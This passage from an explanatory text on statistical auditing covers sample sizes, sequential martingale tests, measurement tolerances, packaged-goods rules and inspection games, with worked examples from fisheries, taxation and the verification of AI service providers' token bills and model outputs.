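which never falls below σ_s, however large n is. With a σ_s of 0.5%, detecting a 3% bias takes 172 checks where 121 would have been enough. The smallest detectable bias is 3.29 × 0.5%, or about 1.6%, so no number of checks can detect a 1% bias at these error probabilities. An auditor who wants to go lower has to calibrate the scale better or use several independent scales.

#### When a few entries carry the whole loss

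The sample-size formula assumes that the mean discrepancy is roughly normally distributed, with the same spread whether or not the declarant is honest. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* points out that falsification widens the spread of D and MUF − D, because the number of falsified items in the sample varies from draw to draw. The distributions of both statistics can then be far from normal.

Suppose the company hides its 15 tonnes in 30 landings, with 500 kg missing from each, and reports the rest honestly. A random sample of 50 contains none of the 30 about 21% of the time. Each under-reported landing in the sample adds 10 tonnes to the estimated shortfall, so the estimate jumps between roughly 0, 10, 20 and 30 tonnes. The estimate is right on average, but a detection probability taken from the normal formula is unreliable. It is safer to apply two tests to the same sample, one for single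 large discrepancies and one for the mean, with a smaller false alarm probability for each so that the total stays acceptable.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

The mean test controls false alarms only if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. An auditor who stops after 30 records because the discrepancies look large loses that control. Testing at the halfway point as well as at the end raises the false alarm probability from 5% to about 8%. If the auditor could keep opening records forever and tested after each one, an honest company would be certain to fail eventually by chance.

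Sequential tests use an alarm threshold that stays valid however often the auditor checks the data. Nuclear analysts have used these tests to detect slow falsification of accounts. *International safeguards for a MOX facility* develops a sequential analysis of MUF − D for a plant that makes fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides.

An auditor can build a sequential test as a series of bets against the declarant's honesty, starting with an imaginary €1. After checking each record, the auditor multiplies the current capital by 1 + λE, where λ is the stake and E is the audited weight minus the declared weight, as a fraction of the audited weight. With λ = 2.75, a record that is 10% too low multiplies the capital by 1.275, and one that is 10% too high multiplies it by 0.725.

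If the company is honest and its errors average zero, these bets are fair, so the expected capital after the next record equals the current capital. Such a process is called a martingale. A test martingale starts at 1, never goes below zero and is a martingale if the company is honest. The auditor raises an alarm when the capital exceeds 1/α, where α is the false alarm probability. If α is 5%, the threshold is €20.

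If the company is honest, the auditor's capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20. Suppose the auditor stops betting once the capital reaches €20. If the chance of getting there were more than 1 in 20, the expected capital would be more than €1, but the auditor starts with €1 and fair bets cannot raise the expected capital. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however many records the auditor opens, even if the auditor checks the capital after each one.

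If the company under-reports by 3%, the capital tends to grow. With σ = 10% and a stake of 2.75, it takes about 75 records on average to reach €20, compared with 121 for the fixed test. The number varies a lot, though, and would exceed 121 in roughly one case in seven, so an auditor limited to 121 checks would detect the under-reporting about 85% of the time with this test, against 95% with the fixed one. A sequential test saves checks when the misreporting is larger than expected, but is less likely to detect it when the number of checks is tightly limited.

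A low stake makes the auditor's capital grow slowly, and a high one can lose all of it in a single bet. At a stake of 2.75, a record more than 36% too high would push the capital below zero, so the auditor has to stake less if honest errors can be that large. The bets are fair only if the auditor's own scale is accurate.

### An audit of billed tokens

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) uses a test martingale to check the bills for AI services. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and providers usually charge a fixed price per token. Here the declared value may be too high, so the evidence for misreporting is the declared value minus the expected value.

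A provider can overstate the token count without changing the text the customer sees, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A model might write "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens: "Tang", "ier", a comma and " Morocco". The provider could report that the model had split " Morocco" into " Mor", "oc" and "co", and charge for six. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues), showed that pricing by the token gives providers a financial reason to do this. They propose removing the incentive by pricing each token by its number of characters, which customers can count for themselves.

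#### How the test works

The auditor sends the provider prompts drawn at random from a fixed collection. For each prompt, the provider returns a reply and the tokens it claims the model used. The auditor cannot see the tokens the model really used, and instead needs the model's next-token probabilities, which are the chances it gives to each possible token at every point in a text. Anyone can obtain these for a model that its developer has published for download. For a private model, a regulator would have to require the provider to give access.

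The auditor can use these probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would use on average for that exact text. The auditor runs the model again but blocks every token that would lead to a different text, so each run produces one possible way of splitting the text into tokens. Blocking makes some splits come up too often, so the auditor corrects for this by weighting each run by the ratio of its probability in the unmodified model to its probability with blocking.

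A weighted average of a few runs is still slightly biased, and the test must avoid a steady bias. Artola Velasco and colleagues remove it by choosing the number of runs, K, at random. Starting from zero, they record how much each additional run changes the weighted average, divide each change by the probability that K is large enough to include that run, and add up the results. As with unevenly sampled records, dividing by these probabilities makes the estimate correct on average.

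The evidence from one reply, E, is the reported number of tokens minus this estimate. E averages zero if the provider is honest, and otherwise it averages the number of extra tokens reported per reply, which the paper calls the misreporting intensity, I. After each reply, the auditor multiplies the capital by 1 + λE and flags the provider if the capital passes 1/α.

#### What the test guarantees

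The false alarm probability is at most α, provided that 1 + λE never goes below zero for an honest provider. The guarantee of detection comes in two forms. With a constant stake, the test is certain to flag a dishonest provider eventually, and the average number of queries is at most

(log(1/α) + log B₊) / (log(1 + λI) − Var(E)λ²/(2B₋²))

where B₋ and B₊ are lower and upper limits on the factor 1 + λE for an honest provider. This holds only if the denominator is positive, which means that the overcharging has to be large enough relative to the random variation in E. With a smaller stake, the test can cover fainter overcharging, but it takes longer.

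If the stake shrinks over time, to λ₀/i at the i-th query, the test eventually catches any steady overcharging, however slight. This supports the paper's claim that the test always detects misreporting, but it has little practical value. With a starting stake of 0.07, the level the researchers used for one of their models, and one extra token per reply, the capital would grow so slowly that it would take more than a billion billion queries to reach the alarm line, by a rough calculation from the formula. All the experiments used constant stakes.

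#### What the experiments found

The researchers simulated providers that served three small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Ministral-8B-Instruct-2410 and Gemma-3-1B-It. They drew prompts from 4,000 short English questions that people had put to chatbots on a public comparison site, and told the models to answer briefly. To set the stake λ, they ran each model with honest reporting on 400 other prompts, found the largest λ that kept 1 + λE positive for all of them, and took 90% of it. This gave stakes of 0.07, 0.13 and 0.19 for Llama, Ministral and Gemma. Each audit ended when the capital passed 20 or after 100 queries.

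In 150 audits of an honest provider for each model, there were no false alarms. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that each model's probability of a false alarm within 100 queries is at most about 2%, below the theoretical limit of 5%.

The dishonest providers used two methods. The first split randomly chosen tokens in two, adding one, two or three tokens to each reply. The second, designed to look plausible, split tokens more carefully and reported the result only if the model would have been reasonably likely to produce every token in it. Otherwise, it reported the original tokens. The test detected both methods after fewer than about 70 replies. Detection was faster when more tokens were added per reply, and the number of queries needed varied more with the second method.

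These numbers are consistent with the betting rule. With a stake of 0.07 and one extra token per reply, the capital grows by at most about 7% per query on average, so reaching 20 takes at least 44 queries on average. With three extra tokens, it takes at least 16. But the replies were short, and longer replies can be split in many more ways. If this makes honest counts vary more, the auditor will have to lower the stake and make more queries to detect the same number of extra tokens.

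#### What a dishonest provider could still do

The test assumes that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. A provider that recognised the auditor's queries could report those accurately and overcharge everyone else. Artola Velasco and colleagues leave open the case of a provider that changes its method over time to avoid detection. *Token Inflation* (2026) reports that a provider could evade a martingale-based audit while overstating its token counts by about 51% overall.

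The test also covers only text that the customer can see. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it but show customers at most a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a request with 2,624 reasoning tokens. Without the hidden text, an auditor cannot work out how many tokens the model needed to write it.

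A provider can also raise the bill by making the model write more than it needs to. The declared token count is then accurate, so comparing it with an audited count would not reveal the padding. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested 15 commercial services for such padding and found behaviour consistent with it in seven.

### Screening without audits

Some signs of misreporting are visible in the declared figures alone. If the law limits each landing to 500 kg, and the company declares 60 landings between 490 and 500 kg but only five between 480 and 490, the figures bunch just below the limit, which suggests that the limit affects what the company declares. The declarations could still be true, because a crew that watches its catch closely might stop fishing at 495 kg.

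Digit patterns can expose invented numbers. People who make up figures tend to favour some final digits over others, whereas the last digit of a precise weight should be nearly random. In many collections of figures that span several orders of magnitude, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. Honest figures can also depart from this pattern. For example, if every landing weighs between 300 and 700 kg, none of the recorded weights will begin with a 1.

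Digit screens are nearly useless for detecting a small, steady under-statement. Figures that follow Benford's law still follow it after someone multiplies them all by 0.97. The last digits also stay nearly random if the declarant calculates the reduced weight to the kilogram. Screens take little work and can cover every record, so they can help an auditor decide where to sample more heavily. To find out how much is missing, the auditor still needs to compare the declarations with audited values.

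## How large a discrepancy should be tolerated?

Even honest declarations rarely match the auditor's figures exactly, because scales differ, clerks misread handwriting, and fish lose water between the boat and the buyer. An auditor therefore needs a tolerance, the largest discrepancy to accept without consequence. Widening the tolerance means that fewer honest declarants fail the audit but more misreporting passes.

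Suppose again that the weights honest crews report scatter around the audited weight with a standard deviation of 10%. The table compares four tolerances for single records. In the last column, a skipper has reduced the reported weight by 30% on top of the usual error.

| Tolerance | Honest records flagged | Honest companies with at least one flag in 50 checks | Records understated by 30% that pass |
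|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | over 99% | 2% |
| 20% | 2% | 68% | 16% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 7% | 50% |
| 40% | 0.003% | 0.2% | 84% |

None of these tolerances does well at both clearing honest records and catching falsified ones. Better measurement would help more than any choice of tolerance. If the scatter fell to 5%, a tolerance of 20% would flag almost no honest records and pass only 2% of the falsified ones.

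### Deriving a tolerance from honest measurements

To find out how much honest figures scatter, an auditor can have the same things measured twice when nobody gains from a wrong answer. NIST's *Statistical Techniques* (2019), from the US agency for measurement standards, gives a formula for the standard deviation of one measurement, based on k such pairs:

s = √(Σd² / 2k)

Here d is the difference within a pair. The sum is divided by 2k because each difference contains the errors of two measurements.

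Suppose inspectors weigh five landings on two harbour scales each, and the differences are 12, −8, 5, −15 and 10 kg. The squares add up to 558, so the standard deviation of a single weighing is √(558/10), or about 7.5 kg. A discrepancy also compares two weighings, the declarant's and the auditor's, so its standard deviation is √2 × 7.5, or about 10.6 kg. For a false alarm probability of 1% per record, the tolerance would be 2.33 × 10.6, or about 25 kg.

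Five pairs give only a rough estimate of the scatter, though. Allowing for this with Student's t distribution raises the multiplier from 2.33 to 3.36 and the tolerance to about 36 kg. With 30 pairs and the same estimate of the scatter, the tolerance would be 26 kg.

The tolerance should also depend on how many records are checked. To keep the false alarm probability at 1% for a whole audit of 50 records, the auditor can allow only 0.02% per record, which requires a multiplier of 3.54 even when the scatter is known precisely. Alternatively, the auditor can keep the narrower tolerance and set an acceptance number above zero.

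The repeated measurements should vary in the ways that honest declarations do. If inspectors use one good scale for a single afternoon, the tolerance will be too tight for crews who use other scales. If they include every worn-out scale in the country, the tolerance will be loose enough to allow a lot of cheating. The tolerance also shouldn't cover gross errors. A clerk who writes 50 kg for 500 kg has made an honest mistake, but a tolerance wide enough to accept it would accept almost anything. An acceptance number handles such cases better.

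### Reporting just inside the limit

Declarants who know the tolerance can under-report up to it, but their random errors limit how close they can safely go. If a company's discrepancies have a scatter of 10% and the tolerance is 23.3%, it can under-report by about 7% and still have a 95% chance of passing a check on one record. A tolerance set to allow for careless declarants lets a careful one under-report by more. If better equipment cuts the company's scatter to 5%, it can under-report by about 15% with the same chance of passing.

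When several checks follow one another, their tolerances compound and more cheating can pass. Suppose a boat catches 100 tonnes and the skipper logs 95. An auditor compares the log with video of the catch, allows a 5% difference and passes it. The crew then gets rid of 5% of the logged fish before landing, so 90.25 tonnes reach the dock. A second auditor compares the landed weight with the log and also allows 5%. The true catch is about 11% above the declared landing (100/90.25 = 1.108), though neither check has failed. Stanley, McElderry and colleagues (2009) raised this possibility in *Monitoring bycatch* for a Canadian fishery with two such checks. With three checks, the true catch could be 17% above the declared landing, and with five, 29%.

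An auditor can close most of this gap by comparing the first quantity directly with the last. A 5% tolerance would be too strict for this comparison, because honest crews' errors at the two steps add up to more than either alone. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the right tolerance for both steps together is √(5² + 5²) = 7.1%. The boat still fails, because its landing is 9.75% below the catch. Over n steps, honest random error grows only with √n, while deliberate under-reporting grows almost in proportion to n, so the comparison becomes more useful as the chain gets longer. It requires an independent measurement at the start of the chain.

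### The two-part rule for packaged goods

Inspectors of packaged food have the same problem, because no filling machine puts exactly 500 g in every bag. NIST's *Handbook 133* (2026), which sets out test procedures for US inspectors, requires the packages in a lot to contain at least the labelled quantity on average. In addition, no single package may fall short by more than a limit called the maximum allowable variation, even if others are overfull.

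Take a lot of 1,000 bags of a dry food labelled 500 g. The inspector draws 24 at random, subtracts the average weight of the packaging, and works out how far each bag is above or below 500 g. According to the tables from NIST, the lot fails if any of the 24 is more than 21.7 g short. (Lots of more than 3,200 need a sample of 48, in which one bag may exceed the limit.)

If the average bag is also short, the inspector multiplies the standard deviation of the 24 errors by a correction factor, which is 0.422 for this sample size. The lot fails if the average shortfall exceeds this product, called the sample error limit. The factor is the 97.5% point of Student's t distribution divided by √24. This part of the rule is therefore a version of the mean-discrepancy test, and a lot whose true average is exactly 500 g fails it about 2.5% of the time. According to NIST, an acceptable lot has a 95% chance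 of passing the sampling plan.

Now suppose the packer's machine has a standard deviation of 4 g and the packer sets it 10 g low. The lot would fail the single-package limit only about 4% of the time, because a bag must be more than 21.7 g short to exceed that limit, which is nearly three standard deviations below the machine's average. But the sample error limit is only about 1.7 g, so the lot is almost certain to fail the test of its average weight.

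A packer with an erratic machine gets a more generous limit on the average shortfall. With a standard deviation of 20 g, the sample error limit is about 8.4 g, which leaves room to set the machine several grams low. But even if the machine's average were correct, about 14% of the bags would be short by more than the single-package limit of 21.7 g, and a sample of 24 would include at least one of them 97% of the time. The single-package limit therefore prevents packers from getting a looser average test by filling bags inconsistently.

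Neither requirement works well against a very small shortfall. If the packer with the 4 g machine sets it 1 g low, about four in five lots still pass. An inspector who keeps a running total would eventually notice, because after 20 lots the average of 480 bags has a standard error of about 0.18 g, and a steady shortfall of 1 g is more than five times that. An inspector who tests the total after every lot needs a sequential test, for the reason given in the previous section.

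### Asymmetric tolerances

The handbook limits underfilling but, except for textiles, not overfilling, because packers already have reasons not to give product away. An auditor looking for under-reporting can likewise limit only positive discrepancies. This also makes the test slightly more sensitive, because for a false alarm probability of 1%, a one-sided limit is 2.33 standard deviations from zero, compared with 2.58 for a two-sided limit.

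The drawback of penalising errors in only one direction is that honest declarants will lean towards the other. US pesticide makers may label a package with its minimum contents instead of its average, and a batch then fails if any package in the sample is below the label. If the filling machine has a standard deviation of 4 g and the sample is 24 packages, a packer would have to aim about 11 g above the label to have a 95% chance of passing. Buyers won't mind the extra pesticide, but a fisheries authority that penalised only under-reporting and used declared catches to estimate fish stocks would get figures that are too high.

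Some honest discrepancies also tend to go in one direction. Flour dries out in the shop, so NIST allows for a moisture loss of 3%, which is 27 g on a 907 g bag. A packer could exploit this by filling bags 3% short at the plant and blaming moisture loss. The handbook therefore treats the allowance as a "gray area" and explicitly not as a tolerance. When the average shortfall of a product such as fresh poultry or pasta is within the allowance, the inspector asks the packer for information such as the results of weight checks on that lot. Evidence that the lot left the plant short should lead to enforcement despite the allowance. Inspectors can also avoid much of the problem by weighing packages at the plant.

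### Undisclosed and random thresholds

If declarants exploit a known tolerance, the auditor could keep it secret or choose it at random. Suppose the auditor replaces a 5% tolerance on the total with one drawn at random between 2% and 8%, after the declarations are in. Ignoring measurement error, a company that under-reports by 4.9% always passed before and now fails 48% of the time. A company can still under-report by up to 2% without any risk of failing.

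But a randomly drawn tolerance treats declarants unequally. Two honest companies whose clerical errors both add up to 4% could get different verdicts from different draws. If the tolerance is fixed but secret, declarants can't tell whether they comply and can't easily contest the result, and anyone who learns the number has an advantage over everyone else. The number may not stay secret anyway, since a company that passes at 3% one year can try 4% the next.

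Drawing the threshold in public from a published range solves the problem of secrecy but not of unequal treatment. The unequal treatment seems much less objectionable if the draw decides only who gets a fuller check, and a fixed, published standard decides who gets a penalty. In many cases a random threshold is probably unnecessary, because an auditor can publish the whole rule without revealing which records will be opened, and everyone then faces the same odds.

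### Graded consequences

Under a sharp limit of 5%, a discrepancy of 4.9% passes and one of 5.1% fails, so a declarant gains a lot by staying just below the limit. The auditor can remove much of this incentive by making the response depend on the size of the discrepancy and the strength of the evidence.

The auditor can correct the declared total by the estimated shortfall, however small, and deduct the difference from next year's quota, so this part of the response needs no tolerance. In the earlier example with 50 audited landings, the correction had a standard error of 7 tonnes, so an honest company would lose several tonnes in some years and gain several in others. These errors average out only if the auditor also corrects in the company's favour. Otherwise, an honest company will lose almost 3 tonnes a year on average.

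Correction recovers at most what the company hid, so penalties are still needed, and they need a tolerance. That tolerance can be fairly wide, because correction already removes the gain from smaller discrepancies when an audit takes place. Before imposing a penalty, the auditor can escalate to a more thorough check. NIST lets inspectors screen products quickly with small or non-random samples, but tells them not to take enforcement action on the results. If a quick check raises suspicion, they have to repeat the test with the full sampling plan.

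### When recomputation is not exact

Auditors of AI services need some tolerance because a verifier who reruns the same model on the same input often gets a different output. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the result, and that order depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input produced 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to pick its top-scoring token every time.

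Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each token is from what the verifier would have produced. The sampler adds random noise, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, to the model's score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a random number generator, so a verifier who knows its starting value, the seed, can reproduce the noise exactly. The verifier runs the provider's whole text through a trusted copy of the model and calculates for each token

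gap = highest total − total of the token that the provider reported

The gap is zero if the provider and the verifier would have picked the same token, which happened for over 98% of tokens when the provider was honest. Rounding differences mostly change the choice between two nearly tied tokens, so they tend to produce small gaps. The verifier caps extreme values and averages the gaps over many tokens.

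#### Setting the threshold

Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold from honest runs, much as an auditor would set a tolerance by weighing the same goods twice. They ran three open models on 2,000 prompts, using two types of chip, one chip or four, and different software. They pooled the gaps from the setups they considered acceptable, then looked for providers whose average gap was larger than this pool would explain, with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm.

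They then simulated dishonest providers. One stored the model's weights with only 4 bits per number, which saves memory and money. Another stored the model's working memory of the text in 8 bits, and a third raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The scores measure how well the test separates honest from dishonest batches at false alarm probabilities below 1%. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

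| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit working memory | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline figure for 4-bit weights, above 0.999 within 300 tokens, is an average over all false alarm probabilities. The 0.98 in the table is more relevant to an auditor who needs to keep false accusations rare.

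This test could not detect the temperature change because the honest setups differed too much from one another. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. What the test can detect therefore depends heavily on which setups count as honest. Honest runs of this model with HuggingFace, a widely used software package, had an average gap of 0.06, larger than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights. A threshold loose enough to accept those runs would also have accepted the 4-bit model. Karvonen and colleagues left the HuggingFace runs out of the main pool and acknowledge that users have to decide which differences are acceptable.

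Karvonen and colleagues also suggest a simpler way to set the threshold, by picking a small deliberate change, such as the 8-bit working memory, and flagging anything that diverges more than that. The tolerance then reflects what the customer will accept, but a verifier would still have to confirm that honest providers can meet it. An earlier method, TOPLOC, uses one threshold for all models, and they say it fails to detect minor changes such as reduced precision.

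#### Gaming the average

A provider can also exploit a tolerance on an average. A common check that needs no seed averages how improbable the reported tokens are under the genuine model. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a provider that used a degraded model and adjusted the temperature until this average matched an honest provider's. The check then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the substitution because a known seed leaves the provider very few tokens to choose from.

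Averages can also hide rare faults. In another simulation, the sampler didn't use the model's scores for 1% of tokens and instead picked at random between the top two candidates. The average gap didn't reveal this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a second statistic, which counted only gaps above the 99.99th percentile, separated the faulty batches perfectly at 10,000 tokens. The researchers recommend running several such tests side by side, which resembles the two-part rule for packaged goods.

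#### What an excessive gap means

Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, checking about 500,000 tokens from each. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise and the need for a seed. They compared each company's average gap with those of known configurations rather than passing or failing it. Groq's gap fell between those for full precision and 8-bit working memory, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of the 8-bit model it advertised. The other three diverged more. Two of these used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much of the difference. A large gap therefore shows that a provider is running something different from the reference, and an auditor has to find out what. A small gap is less reassuring than it looks, because a dishonest provider could run the genuine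 model only for requests at temperature zero.

 

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* is more pessimistic about such checks. It reports that tests on text alone need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, and that variation between runs on commercial servers defeats tests based on the model's probabilities. Its setting is harsher because the auditor has only what an uncooperative provider offers. Token-DiFR, by contrast, needs the model's weights, the sampling procedure and, at ordinary temperatures, the seed. The smallest workable tolerance therefore depends partly on how much the provider discloses.

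Providers can also reduce the variation. Software that always adds numbers in the same order gives identical results on identical hardware, so an auditor with a matching setup could require an exact match. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* recommends trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that can certify which program they ran. The auditor then checks the certificate instead of comparing outputs, but has to trust the hardware.

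## When does the prospect of an audit make reports honest?

The prospect of an audit deters misreporting if declarants expect to lose by it. For a declarant who cares only about the average result, this means

detection probability × penalty > gain

Here the penalty is everything a declarant loses when the auditor finds the misreporting, including the gain from it. For example, if a declarant gains 1 when the auditor misses the misreporting and ends up 4 worse off than an honest declarant when the auditor finds it, the penalty is 5. With a detection probability of p, misreporting yields (1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p on average, which is zero when p is 20%. If p is higher than that, the declarant does better on average by reporting honestly.

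If the auditor recognises only half of the false reports it checks, the audit rate (the share of declarants checked) has to be 40% to reach a detection probability of 20%. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest declarant has a 5% chance of losing 4 by mistake, they lose 0.2 on average, and the detection probability has to exceed 24%.

### Attitudes to risk and beliefs about the audit rate

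The condition for honest reporting comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get from other uses of their time. The expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where p is the probability of punishment, Y is the income with the offence, f is the punishment in money terms and U is the utility of a given income.

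Catching offenders costs money, while a fine only transfers it, so Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society does best with a very low probability of conviction and a very high fine. This combination is an even stronger deterrent to people who dislike risk. But crime statistics suggested that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment, so Becker inferred that they like risk.

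That inference depends on convicted offenders keeping their gains. If they lose them, even someone indifferent to risk responds more to a rise in the probability of detection than to a proportional rise in the loss if caught. In the example above, raising the detection probability by a tenth, from 20% to 22%, lowers the average result of misreporting by 0.10. Raising the loss of 4 by a tenth lowers it by only 0.08.

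Allingham and Sandmo applied the same approach to income tax in 1972. Their taxpayer chooses how much income to declare, which *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo's later review, describes as a choice under uncertainty by someone who dislikes risk. Suppose a taxpayer earns €100,000 and owes €30,000 in tax, and anyone the auditor catches pays the evaded tax plus a fine of the same amount. For each euro of tax evaded, the taxpayer ends up one euro better off if undetected and one euro worse off if caught, so evasion is profitable on average at any audit rate below 50%. Below that rate, a taxpayer indifferent to risk would evade the full €30,000. One with logarithmic utility, a standard way to represent dislike of risk, would evade €28,000 at an audit rate of 30%, €14,000 at 40% and nothing at 50%.

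Dislike of risk reduces how much this taxpayer evades, but it doesn't lower the audit rate needed for complete honesty, because evading a few euros involves hardly any risk. Dislike of risk matters more when the only choices are to evade everything or nothing. The model leaves out moral objections to cheating, and it fits wages poorly, since employers often report them to the tax authority separately.

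Declarants act on what they believe the audit rate to be. The declarant in the first example will misreport if they believe the rate is 10%, even if it is actually 25%. *Tax compliance and perceptions of the risks of detection and criminal prosecution* calls the deterrent effect of fear of detection one of the few consistent findings about tax compliance. Overestimating the audit rate can keep people honest at low cost, but that belief may not last through several years in which nobody they know is audited.

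### The inspection game

So far the audit rate has been fixed. In practice the auditor also reacts to what declarants do, which makes this a game. Suppose an audit costs the auditor 1 and always reveals misreporting in time to prevent any harm, while undetected misreporting costs the auditor 10. Each cell gives the auditor's result first and the declarant's second.

| | Declarant reports honestly | Declarant misreports |
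|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks | −1, 0 | −1, −4 |
| Auditor does not check | 0, 0 | −10, +1 |

In every cell, one side would do better by changing its choice. If the auditor never checks, the declarant misreports, so the auditor prefers to check. The declarant then prefers to report honestly. But checking an honest declarant wastes money, so the auditor stops checking and the declarant misreports again.

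The only Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, is for both sides to choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. The declarant is indifferent when the audit rate is 20%, as before. The auditor is indifferent when the cost of checking, 1, equals the average cost of not checking, which is 10 times the probability of misreporting. The declarant therefore misreports 10% of the time.

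If the penalty rises from 4 to 8, the auditor cuts the audit rate to one in nine, but misreporting stays at 10% because that figure depends only on the auditor's costs. If the auditor also kept the penalty as revenue, the same increase would reduce misreporting from one in 14 to one in 18.

In *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004), Avenhaus solved a similar game for ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Passengers are indifferent between paying and fare-dodging when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. With a €2 fare and a €40 fine, for example, that would be one trip in 20. In equilibrium, the fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. Munich's actual figures roughly matched the predicted rate of checks, but the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of the inspectors' cost. Avenhaus attributed this partly to regular fare-dodgers,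 who often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

### Announcing the audit rate

An auditor who can announce an audit rate and keep to it does better than in the equilibrium above. At a rate just above 20%, honesty is always the declarant's best response. Misreporting then falls from 10% to zero, and the auditor's average loss per declarant falls from 1 to about 0.2. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) call this leadership in *Inspection Games* because the auditor moves first and the declarant responds.

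Avenhaus extends the idea to audits that can raise false alarms. Complete honesty can be an equilibrium if the auditor always verifies and announces how strict the test will be, but not if the auditor decides privately whether to verify. The best test is just strict enough to make cheating unattractive, and the auditor has to accept the false alarms it raises.

If announcing audits makes reports honest, the audits find no under-reporting, and the auditor is tempted to cut them. Declarants who foresee this won't believe the announcement. The auditor can make it more credible by setting aside the money in advance, drawing the sample in public and publishing the number of audits completed.

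A fixed number of inspections creates a further problem if declarants can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods. Suppose there is one inspection for twelve months, and the penalty for being caught is four times the gain from a successful violation. When neither side can commit to a plan, the inspector's best strategy is to inspect with probability 1/16 in the first month, rising to 1/6 in the eleventh, and with certainty in the twelfth if the inspection is still unused. The inspector can follow this schedule without knowing whether there were earlier undetected violations.

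If the inspector commits to the schedule, the inspected party stays honest as long as an inspection remains. After the last one, it can cheat safely until the year ends. An auditor could avoid this by visiting with a 20% chance each month, independently of other months, so that past visits would not help predict the next. This would take 2.4 visits a year on average, and the budget would have to allow for years with more.

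### Audits that depend on the report

The auditor can save effort by checking only the reports that a dishonest person would want to make. Reinganum and Wilde, in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (1985), compared random audits with a cutoff rule, under which the tax authority audits everyone who reports income below a certain level and nobody else. They found that the cutoff rule does at least as well as random audits, and that it is the cheapest way to get truthful reports when taxes and fines are fixed sums.

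Suppose that 1,000 people owe a fixed tax unless they are too poor to pay, and that 100 really are too poor. In the inspection game's terms, auditing 20% of everyone takes 200 audits. Auditing 20% of those who claim to be poor takes only 20 audits and deters false claims just as well, since nobody gains by falsely claiming to be rich. Reinganum and Wilde's rule would require auditing all 100, which would deter false claims even with a much smaller penalty.

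The people the rule selects have no reason to lie. *Engineering & Science* (1986), Caltech's magazine, pointed out that auditing them brings in no extra revenue, but that the authority has to do it anyway to stop people with high incomes from claiming low ones. The authority therefore has to commit to the rule, just as it has to commit to an announced audit rate.

Auditing only reports below a cutoff works less well when the tax rises with income. If the authority never audits reports above €20,000, someone who earns €100,000 can safely report €20,001. Similarly, if a fisheries authority checked only trips with no declared catch, skippers could avoid a check by declaring one box of fish. The auditor can check low reports most often and still draw a small random sample from the rest.

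### Audits that depend on the record

*Regulatory dealing* describes a puzzle about the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency rarely pursues the violations it observes, and the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of compliance, but firms comply much of the time. Harrington's 1988 explanation was that a regulator with limited fines can inspect a trusted group of firms rarely and a watched group more often, and move firms between the groups according to their record.

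Suppose misreporting gains a firm 1 a year, and the law caps the total penalty at 2. If all firms face the same audit rate, that rate must be 50% to keep them honest. Now suppose the regulator audits trusted firms at 10% and watched firms at 40%. A trusted firm that fails an audit becomes watched, and a watched firm that passes one becomes trusted again.

A watched firm that misreports gains 1 and pays 0.8 on average, so it comes out 0.2 ahead this year. But it gives up a 40% chance of returning to the trusted group, where it can misreport with little risk. If the firm values next year's money at 90% of this year's, that chance is worth about 0.5, so the firm stays honest while the regulator is watching it and misreports again once it is trusted.

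Under these rules, a firm spends a fifth of its time in the watched group, and the average audit rate is 16%. If the regulator audited every firm at 16%, the expected penalty would be only 0.32, too small to make any firm honest. Using two groups instead makes firms honest a fifth of the time. It can't make them always honest with these numbers, because a trusted firm gains 1 by misreporting, pays an average penalty of 0.2 and can always report honestly later. Full honesty would require watched status to harm firms in some way besides the extra audits, for instance by delaying permits.

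*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being identical and having known compliance costs. A regulator who doesn't know these costs can easily set the wrong rates. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the scheme in the laboratory. Participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which the paper explained with a simple model of imperfect rationality. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation of the puzzle, in which the agency tolerates violations in some contexts in return for better compliance in others.

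### Lighter penalties for self-correction

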